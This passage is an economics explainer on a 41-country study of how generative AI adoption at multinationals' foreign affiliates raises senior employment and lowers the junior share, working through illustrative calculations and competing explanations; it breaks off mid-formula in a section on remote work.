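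Chandar and Klein Teeselink do not answer this objection in their abstract. Their finding that senior employment at the affiliates shifted toward AI-exposed occupations does little to rule out relocation, because a parent moving senior jobs between countries might favor those occupations anyway. They mostly involve work at a computer, which is the easiest kind to move to another country, especially since remote work became common.

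Counting senior staff across each whole company, including headquarters, would be more informative. If total senior employment grew faster in companies that adopted AI than in similar companies that did not, moving posts between countries could not fully explain the difference. Researchers could also compare affiliates of the same parent company that use AI with those that do not, which would remove the effect of any reorganization that affected all of them equally.

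### Which firms the estimate describes

The estimate applies only to foreign affiliates of multinationals, specifically those whose parents' AI adoption depended on the instrument. It excludes the parents' staff at home and firms that operate in only one country. In the United States, 11.4 percent of employed people work for a company whose ultimate parent is based abroad, according to Revelio Labs' *How foreign owned companies shape the US labor market*. Not all of those companies have adopted AI, so the affiliates the estimate covers probably employ a smaller share.

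Small domestic firms may respond to AI differently from multinationals' affiliates. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that by late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent behind its earlier path, relative to non-adopters. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. A foreign affiliate can be just as small, but it can draw on its parent's money, software and customers, so it may find it easier to expand when AI lowers its costs. An independent accounting practice with 30 employees has no such parent, so growth in senior jobs at multinationals' affiliates is weak evidence that it will hire more senior accountants.

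## How large are the changes, and where do they appear?

When a multinational adopts generative AI, its foreign affiliates end up with 6.7 percent more senior workers and 3 percent fewer juniors than they would otherwise have had, Chandar and Klein Teeselink estimate. The junior share of their staff falls by 1.9 percentage points. All three figures appear in Business Standard. The authors' abstract gives the results in words, and the wording indicates how confident they are in each one:

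| Result | Estimate | How the authors describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of staff | −1.9 percentage points | A finding, without qualification |
| Senior employment | +6.7% | The main source of the fall in the junior share |
| Junior employment | −3% | A lesser source of that fall |
| Total employment | Modest growth | "Suggestive evidence" |
| Seniors' occupations | Shift toward exposed occupations | A finding, without qualification |
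| Juniors' occupations | Shift away from exposed occupations | "Point estimates suggest" |
| Productivity | Modest gains | "Suggestive evidence" |

### How certain the estimates are

Economists usually call evidence suggestive when an estimate points in one direction but its margin of error includes zero, or when the estimate depends on assumptions they cannot fully check. The productivity estimate depends on the study's model, and any errors in the employment figures used in that model also affect the estimate. The evidence that AI made these firms more productive is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changed whom they employ.

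Overall job growth is among the study's less certain results, and the authors claim only suggestive evidence for it. King's College London nevertheless announced the study under the headline "AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally", and the report in Business Standard opens with AI-using companies adding more jobs than other companies.

A study can estimate the junior share more precisely than the headcounts behind it because much of the luck in business affects juniors and seniors alike. An affiliate hires both when it wins a large contract and cuts both when it loses its biggest customer. These swings make the estimates for each group and for total staff less precise, but they mostly cancel out in the junior share.

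The margins of error below are invented for illustration. They assume that the estimates for juniors and seniors are each accurate to within 4.9 points, and that chance errors in the two are strongly correlated (0.8, where 1 means they always move together). The figure for total employment assumes that 27.5 percent of staff are junior.

| Change | Estimate | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
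| Senior employment | +6.7% | +1.8 to +11.6 |
| Junior employment | −3.0% | −7.9 to +1.9 |
| Gap between seniors and juniors | 9.7 points | 6.6 to 12.8 |
| Total employment | +4.0% | −0.7 to +8.7 |

Given these margins of error, senior employment almost certainly grew, both in absolute terms and relative to junior employment. Total employment probably grew and junior employment probably fell, but the true change in either could be zero.

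The 3 percent fall in junior employment is the hardest figure to judge. In their abstract, Chandar and Klein Teeselink mention a fall in junior employment only to say that it is not the main reason for the lower junior share. Yet in the sentence that Business Standard quotes, they call AI labor-saving for juniors without qualification. The estimate for juniors is less than half the size of the one for seniors, so it would need a margin of error less than half as wide to be equally secure.

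### What "over five years" means

In Business Standard's report, "over five years" refers to the length of the data, so dividing the 6.7 percent rise in senior employment by five would understate the yearly effect. If the effect took two years to build up after adoption, it added more than 3 percent a year to senior employment.

The figures are differences from control affiliates, though the phrase also makes them sound like simple growth between 2021 and 2026. If senior employment at the control affiliates grew by 10 percent over some period, a 6.7 percent effect means that it grew by about 17 percent at adopters' affiliates (1.10 × 1.067 ≈ 1.17). If junior employment at the controls grew by 5 percent, a 3 percent loss means that it still grew by nearly 2 percent at adopters' affiliates (1.05 × 0.97 ≈ 1.02). An affiliate can therefore be part of the "decline" in junior employment even if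 it has more juniors than before.

Raw growth figures can show a much larger gap between senior and junior employment. International Business Times' *AI Is Creating More Jobs For Experienced Workers* (2026) reports US figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Since late 2022, senior employment at AI-adopting companies has grown by 31 percent and junior employment by 6 percent. This 25-point gap compares with 9.7 points in the 41-country study. The gaps would differ anyway because the two studies cover different firms, but Revelio's also includes the effects of everything else that has favored senior staff at those companies since 2022.

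A single figure also doesn't show how the effect changes over time. It may be an average over the whole period after adoption, or an estimate for one point in that period. If the junior share keeps falling the longer a company uses AI, an average of 1.9 points would combine a small fall in the first months with a larger one later. Most of the change would then still be to come at companies that adopted AI recently.

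### Where the 1.9 points come from

Take an affiliate with 100 staff, 27.5 of them junior and 72.5 senior (a part-timer counts as half), and suppose that only AI adoption changes these numbers:

| | Juniors | Seniors | Total staff | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 27.5 | 72.5 | 100.0 | 27.5% |
| Only junior employment changes | 26.7 | 72.5 | 99.2 | 26.9% |
| Only senior employment changes | 27.5 | 77.4 | 104.9 | 26.2% |
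| Both change | 26.7 | 77.4 | 104.0 | 25.6% |

With both changes, the junior share falls by 1.9 points, as in the study. If the number of juniors stayed the same, the share would still fall by 1.3 points. Senior growth therefore accounts for about two thirds of the drop, which fits the study's statement that the decline comes primarily from seniors.

The starting share of 27.5 percent is an inference from the published estimates, not a figure that the authors report. If *p* is the starting share, written as a fraction, a 6.7 percent rise in seniors and a 3 percent fall in juniors lower the junior share by this many percentage points:

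drop = 9.7 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (1.067 − 0.097 × *p*)

If juniors start at 27.5 percent of staff (*p* = 0.275), their share falls by 1.86 points, which rounds to 1.9. At an affiliate with 400 juniors and 600 seniors, it would fall by 2.3 points, so a starting share of 40 percent is probably too high for the typical affiliate in the study. Because the published estimates are rounded, any starting share between about 25 and 33 percent would fit them.

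A starting junior share of about 73 percent would also give a drop of 1.9 points. But an affiliate with that share would lose more juniors than it gained seniors, so its total staff would shrink slightly. Total staff grows only if juniors make up less than about 69 percent of it (6.7 ÷ 9.7). The evidence that total staff grew is only suggestive, but it favors the lower starting share.

Together, a 6.7 percent rise in seniors and a 3 percent fall in juniors increase the number of seniors per junior by 10 percent (1.067 ÷ 0.97 = 1.10). Measured in logarithms, senior growth accounts for 68 percent of that increase, whether an affiliate starts with 20 percent juniors or 60 percent.

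The three estimates may be less consistent with each other than this example suggests. Economists often estimate the effects on shares and headcounts separately, and the calculations can weight affiliates differently. For example, an affiliate with 10 staff might replace one of its five juniors with a senior, while another with 1,000 staff, 250 of them junior, changes nothing. The junior share falls by 10 points at the small affiliate and by zero at the large one, an average of 5 points. But across all 1,010 workers, the number of juniors falls from 255 to 254, and the junior share falls by only 0.1 points. If small affiliates have more weight in the 1.9-point estimate than in the percentage changes, the true starting share could be well outside the range of 25 to 33 percent.

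In this example, the affiliate gains about five senior workers and loses less than one junior worker, so most of the added senior jobs are not matched by lost junior jobs.

Headcounts also don't show where the new seniors came from. The affiliate could have hired all five from other companies, or it could have promoted five of its own juniors and hired four new ones as replacements. The junior share would fall by about the same amount either way, but in the second case the fall would partly reflect juniors being promoted.

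For people looking for a first job, the number of openings matters more than the number of juniors already employed, and openings can fall faster. If 30 percent of the affiliate's juniors leave or move up each year, it must hire about 8.3 juniors a year to keep its total at 27.5. To finish the first year after adoption with 3 percent fewer juniors, it would hire about 7.4, a cut of 10 percent. If the 3 percent fall were spread over three years, it would have to cut junior hiring by only about 5 percent a year.

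### Which occupations change

Total senior employment rose by 6.7 percent, and AI-exposed occupations came to account for a larger share of it. Senior employment in those occupations must therefore have risen by more than 6.7 percent. The shift in share alone would not show this, because the share could grow even if the number of seniors fell in every occupation.

If total junior employment fell by 3 percent and the share of it in exposed occupations also fell, then junior employment in those occupations fell by more than 3 percent.

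At the affiliate with 100 staff, the changes might look like this. The totals for juniors and seniors come from the study's estimates, but the division by occupation is invented:

| | Before adoption | After adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors in exposed occupations | 40.0 | 44.0 | +10.0% |
| Seniors in other occupations | 32.5 | 33.4 | +2.6% |
| Juniors in exposed occupations | 15.0 | 14.1 | −6.0% |
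| Juniors in other occupations | 12.5 | 12.6 | +0.6% |

The study's estimates for both junior and senior workers are largest in occupations where AI can do much of the work, which is consistent with an effect of AI. This pattern is the main support for calling AI labor-saving for juniors and labor-expanding for seniors in those occupations. If an insurer's affiliate were simply growing, it would need more senior workers in less exposed jobs such as maintenance, as well as more senior claims adjusters. If its managers had come to prefer experienced people in general, they would hire fewer junior maintenance workers as well as fewer junior clerks.

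The pattern also helps separate the two parts of the study's model, productivity and task content. A productivity effect that raises demand for all workers equally cannot make senior employment grow faster in exposed occupations than in others. The difference must come from changes in task content or from another factor that affects occupations unevenly, such as outsourcing.

The evidence is weaker for juniors because the study relies on point estimates. If those estimates are wrong and junior employment fell by 3 percent in exposed and other occupations alike, the fall would look less like AI taking over junior tasks and more like a general decision to hire fewer beginners. Another result from Chandar and his Stanford colleagues, also reported by Business Standard, gives the study's estimates some support. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than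 it would be if it had grown in line with employment in less exposed jobs. But that result is based on workers' age rather than job level, and on a comparison of occupations rather than of firms that do and don't use AI.

#### Computer and mathematical roles

Programmers, systems analysts, statisticians and similar workers are among the most exposed to AI. According to Business Standard, employment in computer-related and mathematical roles rose by 0.8 percentage points at companies that adopted AI, and these roles shifted toward senior workers.

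A rise in percentage points normally means a rise in a share, so these roles probably became a larger share of all staff. Suppose they made up 10 of the affiliate's 100 staff before adoption. Afterward they would make up 10.8 percent of 104, or about 11.2 people. Their number would have grown by 12 percent, about three times as fast as total staff. If they had made up 30 of the 100, as they might at a software company, the same 0.8-point rise would mean their number grew by about 7 percent.

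The unit matters because, if the newspaper had meant that the number of people in these roles grew by 0.8 percent, that growth would have been slower than the growth in total staff, and the roles' share of staff would have fallen. Readers would then conclude that AI adopters are moving away from computing work.

Junior computing jobs can decline even when computing employment grows. If the affiliate's 10 computing staff were three juniors and seven seniors, a change to 2.8 juniors and 8.4 seniors would increase total computing employment by 12 percent but reduce junior jobs by about 7 percent.

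Some of the new computing staff may be AI specialists, and hiring them could be what marked the company as an adopter. In the example, though, only 1.4 of the 4.9 additional seniors are in computing. Even if all of those were AI specialists, more than two thirds of the senior growth would be in other occupations. At the software company with 30 computing staff, similar assumptions would put about half of the senior growth in computing, so AI specialists could account for a much larger share of it.

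### Which countries show the shift

Business Standard reports a shift away from lower-level workers in "numerous countries, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK". These economies are very different. The UK is rich and depends heavily on services, Saudi Arabia relies on oil and foreign workers, and Brazil is considerably poorer than either. A change in British payroll taxes or Saudi rules on hiring citizens might reduce junior employment in that country, but could not explain the shift in all three.

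The published accounts mention no country without the shift, but chance alone would probably hide it in some of the 41. Suppose AI lowered the junior share by exactly 1.9 points in every country, and each country's estimate had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.5 points. About four countries would then appear to have a stable or rising junior share. Only about ten would show a statistically significant fall, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance. AI could therefore have the same effect in a country where no fall shows up as it does elsewhere.

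The country results, like the overall estimate, cover only foreign affiliates, so the result for the United Kingdom could include a French bank's employees in London but not a British bank's.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink also write that "junior employment losses run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies." This refers to the number of juniors, not their share of staff. Suppose junior employment fell by 5 percent in rich economies and 1 percent in poorer ones, while senior employment rose by 6.7 percent in both. In an affiliate that started with 27.5 percent juniors, the junior share would fall by 2.3 percentage points in a rich economy and 1.5 points in a poorer one. Junior losses would be five times as deep in the rich economy, but the junior share would fall only about one and a half times as much, because senior growth lowers the share in both.

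Junior losses may be deeper in richer economies because affiliates there use AI more. A parent company may buy an AI system for all its offices, but staff can use it only if they have fast internet, digital records and a version that works well in their language. If 80 percent of affiliates in rich economies used the system and 40 percent did elsewhere, average junior losses would be twice as deep in rich economies, even with the same effect at each affiliate that used it.

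Lower pay may also help explain the smaller losses in poorer economies. A company saves more by doing without a junior analyst in London than in São Paulo, while the software may cost about the same in both cities. If the losses are smaller because of low AI use, they should deepen as more offices there start using it, but if low pay is the reason, the difference could last much longer.

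## Why would AI save junior labor and add senior demand?

In experiments, novices often gain more from generative AI than experienced workers do. Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that people with access to ChatGPT worked much faster and produced better work, and that those of lower ability benefited most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond later studied customer-support agents who had help from an AI assistant, and novices again gained most. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, put the agents' average productivity gain at roughly 14 percent, while *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce. A job postings-driven analysis* (2026) puts it at about 15 percent. Younger, less experienced workers also seem to adopt AI more readily, according to a review by Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026).

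The junior share fell at the affiliates of companies that adopted AI, even though beginners would seem a bargain if AI let them work almost as well as veterans for a beginner's salary.

Part of the answer is that AI's greater benefit to novices is clearest on simple tasks. On complex tasks, experiments disagree about whether novices or experienced workers gain more. Experiments also fix who does which work. An experiment can show that a new support agent answers customers faster with AI, but not whether the company would still assign those customers to a new agent, or to any person.

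### AI takes some junior tasks and speeds up the rest

Hosseini and Lichtinger built a framework, revised in May 2026, to reconcile the experiments with the employment data. In it, a firm needs workers to do tasks that range from simple to complex. Juniors do the simpler ones, where they are cheaper, and seniors do the rest. AI takes over the simplest tasks completely. It also makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, and helps juniors more than seniors.

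Take the insurer's affiliate with 400 juniors and 600 seniors, and suppose that it handles a fixed number of claims, each of which needs every task done once. The juniors are spread evenly over ten tasks. All the effects of AI below are invented:

| Step | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 600 |
| AI takes over one of the ten junior tasks | 360 | 600 |
| On the other tasks, juniors become 20% more productive and seniors 10% | 300 | 545 |
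| Small claims pass from seniors to juniors | 320 | 529 |

The loss of 40 juniors in the second row is a displacement effect, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's work. Another 60 are lost because the work is faster. If the number of claims stays the same, 300 people can now do what 360 did. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a productivity effect, but it is nearly the reverse of the one in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model, where higher productivity makes the firm grow.

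The last row shows a reallocation effect, the only one that helps juniors. Before AI, the small claims needed 18 seniors or 24 juniors. If a junior earns 80 percent of a senior's salary, 24 juniors cost as much as 19.2 seniors, so the insurer used seniors. With AI, the same claims need 16.4 seniors or 20 juniors, and 20 juniors cost as much as 16 seniors, so the work moves to juniors. If juniors had been much worse at these claims before AI, it would not have made them cheaper than seniors, and the work would have stayed with seniors.

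Novices gain most from AI in this example, as they do in the experiments, but the affiliate still ends up with a fifth fewer of them.

The result depends partly on how easily a firm can replace one task with another. In the framework, AI multiplies the number of juniors on each task that they keep by

(cost after ÷ cost before)^*σ* × (1 + *δ*)^(*σ* − 1)

Here "cost" is what the firm pays to produce a unit of output, *δ* (delta) is the rise in junior productivity, and *σ* measures how easily tasks can replace each other. In the table, every claim needs every task, so *σ* is zero and the formula gives 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83. If *σ* is 1.5 and AI lowers costs by 10 percent, the formula gives 0.94. The firm uses the juniors' faster work more, but it also relies more on the tasks AI has made cheaper, so it still wants 6 percent fewer juniors per task. When *σ* is 1 or less, demand for juniors can rise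 only through reallocation.

Firms seem to reallocate few tasks between junior and senior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI-exposed tasks disappeared from junior job advertisements, with no similar change in senior ones. Tasks that used to belong mainly to seniors did not measurably move into junior advertisements.

Some evidence also suggests that displacement matters more than faster work. In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that changes in employment were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. If firms were cutting juniors mainly because each one got more done, the losses should be just as visible in occupations where AI assists people.

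Senior growth is harder to explain this way. In the example, seniors lose a little work to juniors and do the rest faster, so their number falls by 12 percent. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their framework holds output fixed and that rising senior employment would have to come from something outside it, such as firm growth or changes in wages.

If the affiliate handled 21 percent more claims, it would need 387 juniors and 640 seniors, almost exactly matching the 3 percent fall and 6.7 percent rise that Chandar and Klein Teeselink estimate. But 21 percent is a lot of growth for companies whose productivity gains they call modest. If AI's effects were weaker, less growth would be needed. However, as long as *σ* is at most 1 and wages do not change, AI by itself never raises the demand for seniors in this framework, so growth would still have to be at least 6.7 percent. The framework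 therefore explains well why demand for juniors falls relative to demand for seniors, but something else probably raises the demand for seniors.

### Juniors for routine problems, seniors for exceptions

Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that firms use hierarchies to save expert time. Juniors look at every problem first, solve the common ones and pass the rest to seniors. Ide and Talamàs have since used this kind of model to study how AI affects people with different knowledge and roles.

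Whether AI raises or lowers the demand for seniors in such a hierarchy depends on what it does to the flow of exceptions. Suppose that a claims department receives 100,000 claims a year. A junior can review 1,000 of them and passes on 20 percent, and a senior can resolve 400 exceptions:

| Who reviews the claims first | Exceptions | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors alone | 20,000 | 100 | 50 |
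| Juniors with an AI adviser, who pass on only 10% | 10,000 | 100 | 25 |
| Juniors for 60,000 claims, AI for 40,000, of which it passes on 30% | 24,000 | 60 | 60 |

An AI system that replaces juniors can increase the need for senior labor if it refers more exceptions to seniors than the juniors did. A system that coaches juniors saves senior labor, because juniors can solve more problems without asking for help.

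This explanation needs less growth than Hosseini and Lichtinger's framework does. If claims rise 4 percent to 104,000, and AI reviews 7,000 of them and passes on 28 percent of those, the department needs 97 juniors and a little over 53 seniors. Both figures are close to the study's estimates. Without growth in claims, AI would have to pass on about 65 percent of the claims it reviewed to produce the same figures, and few insurers would keep paying for such a system.

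It also fits the shift of senior employment toward AI-exposed occupations, where AI would be generating the exceptions. But the experiments on novices mostly studied AI as a coach. The support agents' assistant helped them answer customers themselves, which should have reduced how often they needed to ask their supervisors. Companies would have to be using AI rather differently from those experiments for the hierarchy to favor seniors.

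Earlier kinds of AI seem to have had a different effect on hierarchies. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* that US firms that invested in AI moved toward flatter hierarchies and more educated workforces. AI would be expected to flatten hierarchies if it lets people solve more problems without going to a superior. If generative AI is now leading firms to add senior staff, it is not simply continuing the older trend.

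### Which part of the job AI takes

AI can do a third of the work in each of two jobs and affect those jobs very differently. An accountant can spend more time on audits if AI files the expense reports. But when a chatbot can handle some of every kind of inquiry, a customer-service agent has less other work to move to.

Hampole and colleagues measured this difference across occupations in US firms between 2010 and 2023. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI lowered its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. But where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could move their effort to the others, and a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised the occupation's share by about 7.5 percent.

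Hampole and colleagues also addressed the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI. Some firms had long recruited from universities that later turned out many AI graduates, which made AI specialists easier for them to hire. Using this hiring advantage as an instrument, they found that adoption increased revenue, profits and employment. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed. Growth at the adopting firms slightly more than offset this decline. Because the data end in 2023, these results mostly concern AI from before ChatGPT.

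If the idea also applies to seniority, it would explain both halves of the 41-country result. An adjuster might have AI write reports and spend more time negotiating settlements, while AI might do part of nearly every task in a clerk's job. This is an extrapolation, because Hampole and colleagues compared occupations rather than career stages. Testing it would take separate exposure scores for junior and senior tasks, since a single score for each occupation hides the difference.

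It may also matter whether AI takes the easy or the difficult parts of a job. King's College London reports that in Klein Teeselink's earlier study with Daniel Carey, job postings fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations with many tasks exposed to automation, but the outcome depended on which tasks were exposed. In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), an interview conducted four months before the 41-country study came out, Klein Teeselink explained that if AI does the hard parts, more people can do the job and its pay falls. If AI does the easy parts, the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people qualify, and pay may rise.

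Entry-level jobs include many easy tasks. A trainee analyst might spend six hours a day collecting figures and two interpreting them. If AI collects the figures, the firm needs someone who can interpret them all day, and it may advertise for a person with three years' experience. *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, by Vincent Rost and Fabian Stephany, calls this "seniorisation". It cites Westby and colleagues, who studied software vacancies and found that junior openings declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that the remaining junior openings called for more experience, problem-solving and communication.

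This is compatible with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding of no movement of senior tasks into junior advertisements. A job can become harder on average by losing its easy tasks, even if it gains no hard ones.

Seniorisation could account for some of the growth in senior employment in the 41-country study. If the employment records count the analyst with three years' experience as senior, one junior job has become one senior job, although most of the duties are the same. Such changes would raise senior employment only as much as they lowered junior employment. At the affiliate with 100 staff, the study's estimates imply about five more seniors and less than one fewer junior, so relabeled jobs can explain only a small part of the senior growth, unless the affiliate would otherwise have added juniors too.

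Research by Giné, Azar and a co-author, reported by the Spanish business school IESE (2025), found that wages fell in the US industries most exposed to AI, especially for juniors. If firms were mainly turning junior jobs into more expert ones, the pay of the juniors they still hired should have held up better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay, which is no sign of a rising premium for juniors either.

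### Directing and checking the AI

AI can produce a draft in seconds, but somebody has to decide what to ask for and whether the answer is right, which usually takes experience.

A hypothetical consultancy writes 1,000 market reports a year. A junior used to draft each report in ten hours, and a senior checked it in one. AI now produces the draft, but the senior needs two hours to verify the sources. Junior hours fall from 10,000 to zero, and senior hours double from 1,000 to 2,000. If seniors had drafted the reports themselves, in six hours each, the same tool would have cut their hours by two thirds. AI that needs checking increases senior hours only if it replaces work that other people used to do, or if it increases the amount of work so much that seniors have far more to check.

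Klein Teeselink said in the interview with Singh that he now has AI write his code and then checks it, so he may no longer need a research assistant for that work. That would remove a junior job without adding a senior one. But he also expected an enormous increase in the amount of code, much of it produced by people who cannot tell whether it is correct, which would increase demand for experts who can.

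*Complement or substitute?* (2024) analyzes ten million US job postings from 2018 to 2024 and finds that as AI spread, demand rose for skills that complement it and fell for some that it can replace, even in jobs that do not involve AI. This evidence is about skills rather than seniority, so it supports the explanation only if senior workers have more of the complementary skills. Johnston and Makridis's finding that employment rose where AI needs human collaboration is also indirect evidence.

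*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that about 35 percent of the new tasks AI chatbots create for their users involve reviewing the output or ensuring that it complies with rules, such as checking legal accuracy. But at workplaces without an AI policy, only about 8 percent of users have taken on new tasks. The share is about twice as high where employers actively support the technology.

If 16 percent of seniors have new tasks, about a third of those seniors review AI output, and reviewing takes up a fifth of their time, the extra work would equal very roughly 1 percent of senior employment, well short of 6.7 percent. But chatbots that answer one question at a time may be a poor guide to AI agents, which produce much more material. Chen and Stratton found that the speed of human review had become the bottleneck for software teams that used agents. Checking may therefore explain more of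 the senior growth in software than in most other work, and more in 2026 than in 2023.

If this explanation is right, senior employment should grow most where AI's mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and it should keep growing as companies use AI more. It could fall again if AI became reliable enough to need little review.

### Hiring people to introduce AI

Companies also need people to install AI systems, connect them to company data, write rules for their use and redesign the work around them. According to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, this work makes up 26 percent of the new tasks. *Payrolls to Prompts* raises the possibility that demand for workers who deploy and maintain AI will grow faster than AI replaces labor.

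The work suits seniors, because someone who has never handled a disputed claim can hardly redesign how an insurer handles them. But much of the work ends once the new system is running. If the affiliate with 600 seniors hires 20 more for a two-year project and keeps five of them for maintenance, its senior employment rises by 3.3 percent, then falls to 0.8 percent above its starting level.

The shift toward senior computing jobs in the 41-country study offers some support for the idea that adopting AI temporarily raises demand for experienced workers to redesign how work is done. The shift may understate this demand, because computing staff would not include, for example, an experienced insurance adjuster who helps redesign the claims process. An estimate that covers only the first few years after adoption could easily mix this temporary demand with permanent demand.

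### Junior hiring as the easiest place to cut

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment began to fall soon after the release of ChatGPT, which is surprisingly early for automation. They suggest that firms may have acted on what they expected AI to do rather than what it already did.

Hiring a junior is an investment, so doubts about the future matter more for juniors than for experienced people, who are useful at once. Suppose a new claims clerk costs an insurer $15,000 more than she produces in her first year, then brings in $10,000 a year for three years. The insurer gains $15,000 in total by hiring her. If there is an even chance that AI will do her job from the second year on, the expected gain is zero. An experienced clerk who brings in $5,000 a year from the start is worth hiring even if AI takes over the job in the second year. The insurer may therefore stop recruiting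 beginners even though AI has not yet taken over any of their work, and fill urgent gaps with experienced people.

A hiring freeze also avoids severance pay, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the decline in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring. In late 2022, companies began to mention AI more often in calls with investors, and early the next year some prominent companies publicly linked changes in their hiring to AI. All this fits their explanation, but they could not test it directly.

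Klein Teeselink gave a similar explanation for his earlier finding that firms in the United Kingdom with more exposure to AI hired less. He told Singh that firms might be holding back because they did not know whether they would need people in a few years.

If so, some of the loss could be temporary, because firms that had expected too much of AI would start recruiting juniors again once they realized their mistake. Caution about hiring beginners can explain the 3 percent fall in junior employment and some replacement of juniors by experienced recruits. But it does not explain why an affiliate would have more seniors than it otherwise needs, so most of the 6.7 percent rise in senior employment remains unexplained.

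### What German managers chose

Rost and Stephany describe four mechanisms that could lower the demand for juniors, and use an experiment to try to tell them apart. Besides seniorisation, they consider the productivity paradox, in which firms need fewer juniors because each gets more done; task substitution, in which AI takes over simple tasks; and a new partnership between seniors and AI, in which seniors give AI the work they used to give juniors.

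In mid-2026 they surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Each manager imagined that their firm had a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. For a randomly chosen half, this was standardized work, such as data maintenance and simple research. For the others, it was work that required judgment and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee.

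The average was 3.2 for standardized work, slightly toward using AI, and about half a point lower for complex work, toward hiring someone. This gap favors task substitution as the explanation, since the type of work should have made little difference if juniors were losing out simply because they were juniors.

The comparison supports task substitution less than it seems to, because the question was specifically about replacing a hire with AI. A manager who needed fewer juniors because the existing ones had become faster had no way to report that. The productivity paradox could therefore be affecting the same firms without showing up in the answers.

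The evidence for a partnership between seniors and AI is mixed. Managers considered human review of AI output more important for complex tasks, as this mechanism predicts, but only by 0.15 points, partly because they already rated it at 4.3 for standardized ones. Rost and Stephany had also predicted that managers would expect to hire more experienced staff because of AI. They found the opposite:

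| Expected effect of AI on hiring over two years | Entry-level | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

These managers expected to shift toward experienced workers relative to juniors, but not to increase their hiring of experienced workers. Their expectations match the falling junior share in the 41-country study, but not its growth in senior employment. However, the firms are quite different, since half of the German firms had 38 employees or fewer, and many will have less room to expand than a multinational's affiliate. The managers were also predicting their own behavior, while the 41-country study recorded what companies did. The survey is still a reason for caution about treating senior growth as a general consequence of AI.

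### Telling the explanations apart

In the abstract of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink explain their results only through the two parts of their model, firm-wide productivity and the task content of each type of worker. The terms "labor saving" and "labor expanding" describe the outcome, not its cause. Klein Teeselink came closest to an explanation when he told Singh that working with AI usually takes expertise in the subject, and that judging AI's output complements the technology while producing the same output competes with it. But he was talking about his earlier research and did not offer this to explain the 41-country results.

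The study's pattern seems to require at least two explanations. Task substitution has the best evidence for juniors, because researchers have observed the tasks disappearing from job advertisements. The evidence for seniors is weaker. Firm growth probably explains part of the increase, and the need to handle exceptions and check AI's work could explain the rest, but nobody has yet measured enough of that work to account for a 6.7 percent rise.

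Some observations would help to separate the explanations:

| What researchers might observe | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Sales grow at least as fast as senior employment | Growth of the firm is enough to explain the additional seniors |
| Seniors receive more difficult cases per customer after AI takes over first reviews | AI is replacing the lower level of a knowledge hierarchy |
| Senior employment grows most in occupations where AI can do a few tasks completely | Seniors are moving their effort to the tasks AI leaves them |
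| Seniors spend more of their week reviewing AI output | Checking creates senior work |
| Senior employment peaks about two years after adoption and then falls back | Companies hired seniors to introduce AI |
| Junior hiring falls before juniors' tasks change, and later recovers | Firms were cutting where it was easiest |
| Advertisements for junior jobs offer more pay and ask for more experience | Junior jobs are becoming more senior |

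Chandar and Klein Teeselink's data could support some of these tests. Their job postings might show whether advertisements for junior jobs dropped tasks before or after junior hiring slowed. The data also cover about three years of employment after adoption at companies that adopted AI in early 2023, which is long enough to see whether a two-year bulge in senior staff has begun to shrink. Sales figures and records of how seniors spend their time would have to come from the companies.

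## Could something other than AI explain the shift?

Generative AI arrived while other large changes were affecting the labor market. The pandemic had moved much office work home, central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and the hiring boom that followed the lockdowns ended. Any of these could have reduced firms' demand for junior workers.

To explain the results of *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, another cause must have affected the adopters' affiliates more than the control affiliates, at around the time the adopters' parent companies adopted AI. A change that affected both groups equally would cancel out. The cause must also account for the 6.7 percent rise in senior employment, which is the larger part of the result, and for the shift of seniors toward AI-exposed occupations.

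### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious alternative explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists risk mistaking its effects for those of AI, because the two affect mostly the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

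Working from home can make juniors less attractive to employers because supervising them takes more of a manager's time and they learn more slowly without colleagues nearby. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers received 18.3 percent more feedback when they worked close to their coworkers.

In their model, hiring a junior is partly an investment in a future senior. The value of a junior to the firm is roughly

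(yearly profit + *λ* × value of a senior) ÷ (*λ* + quit rate + interest rate)

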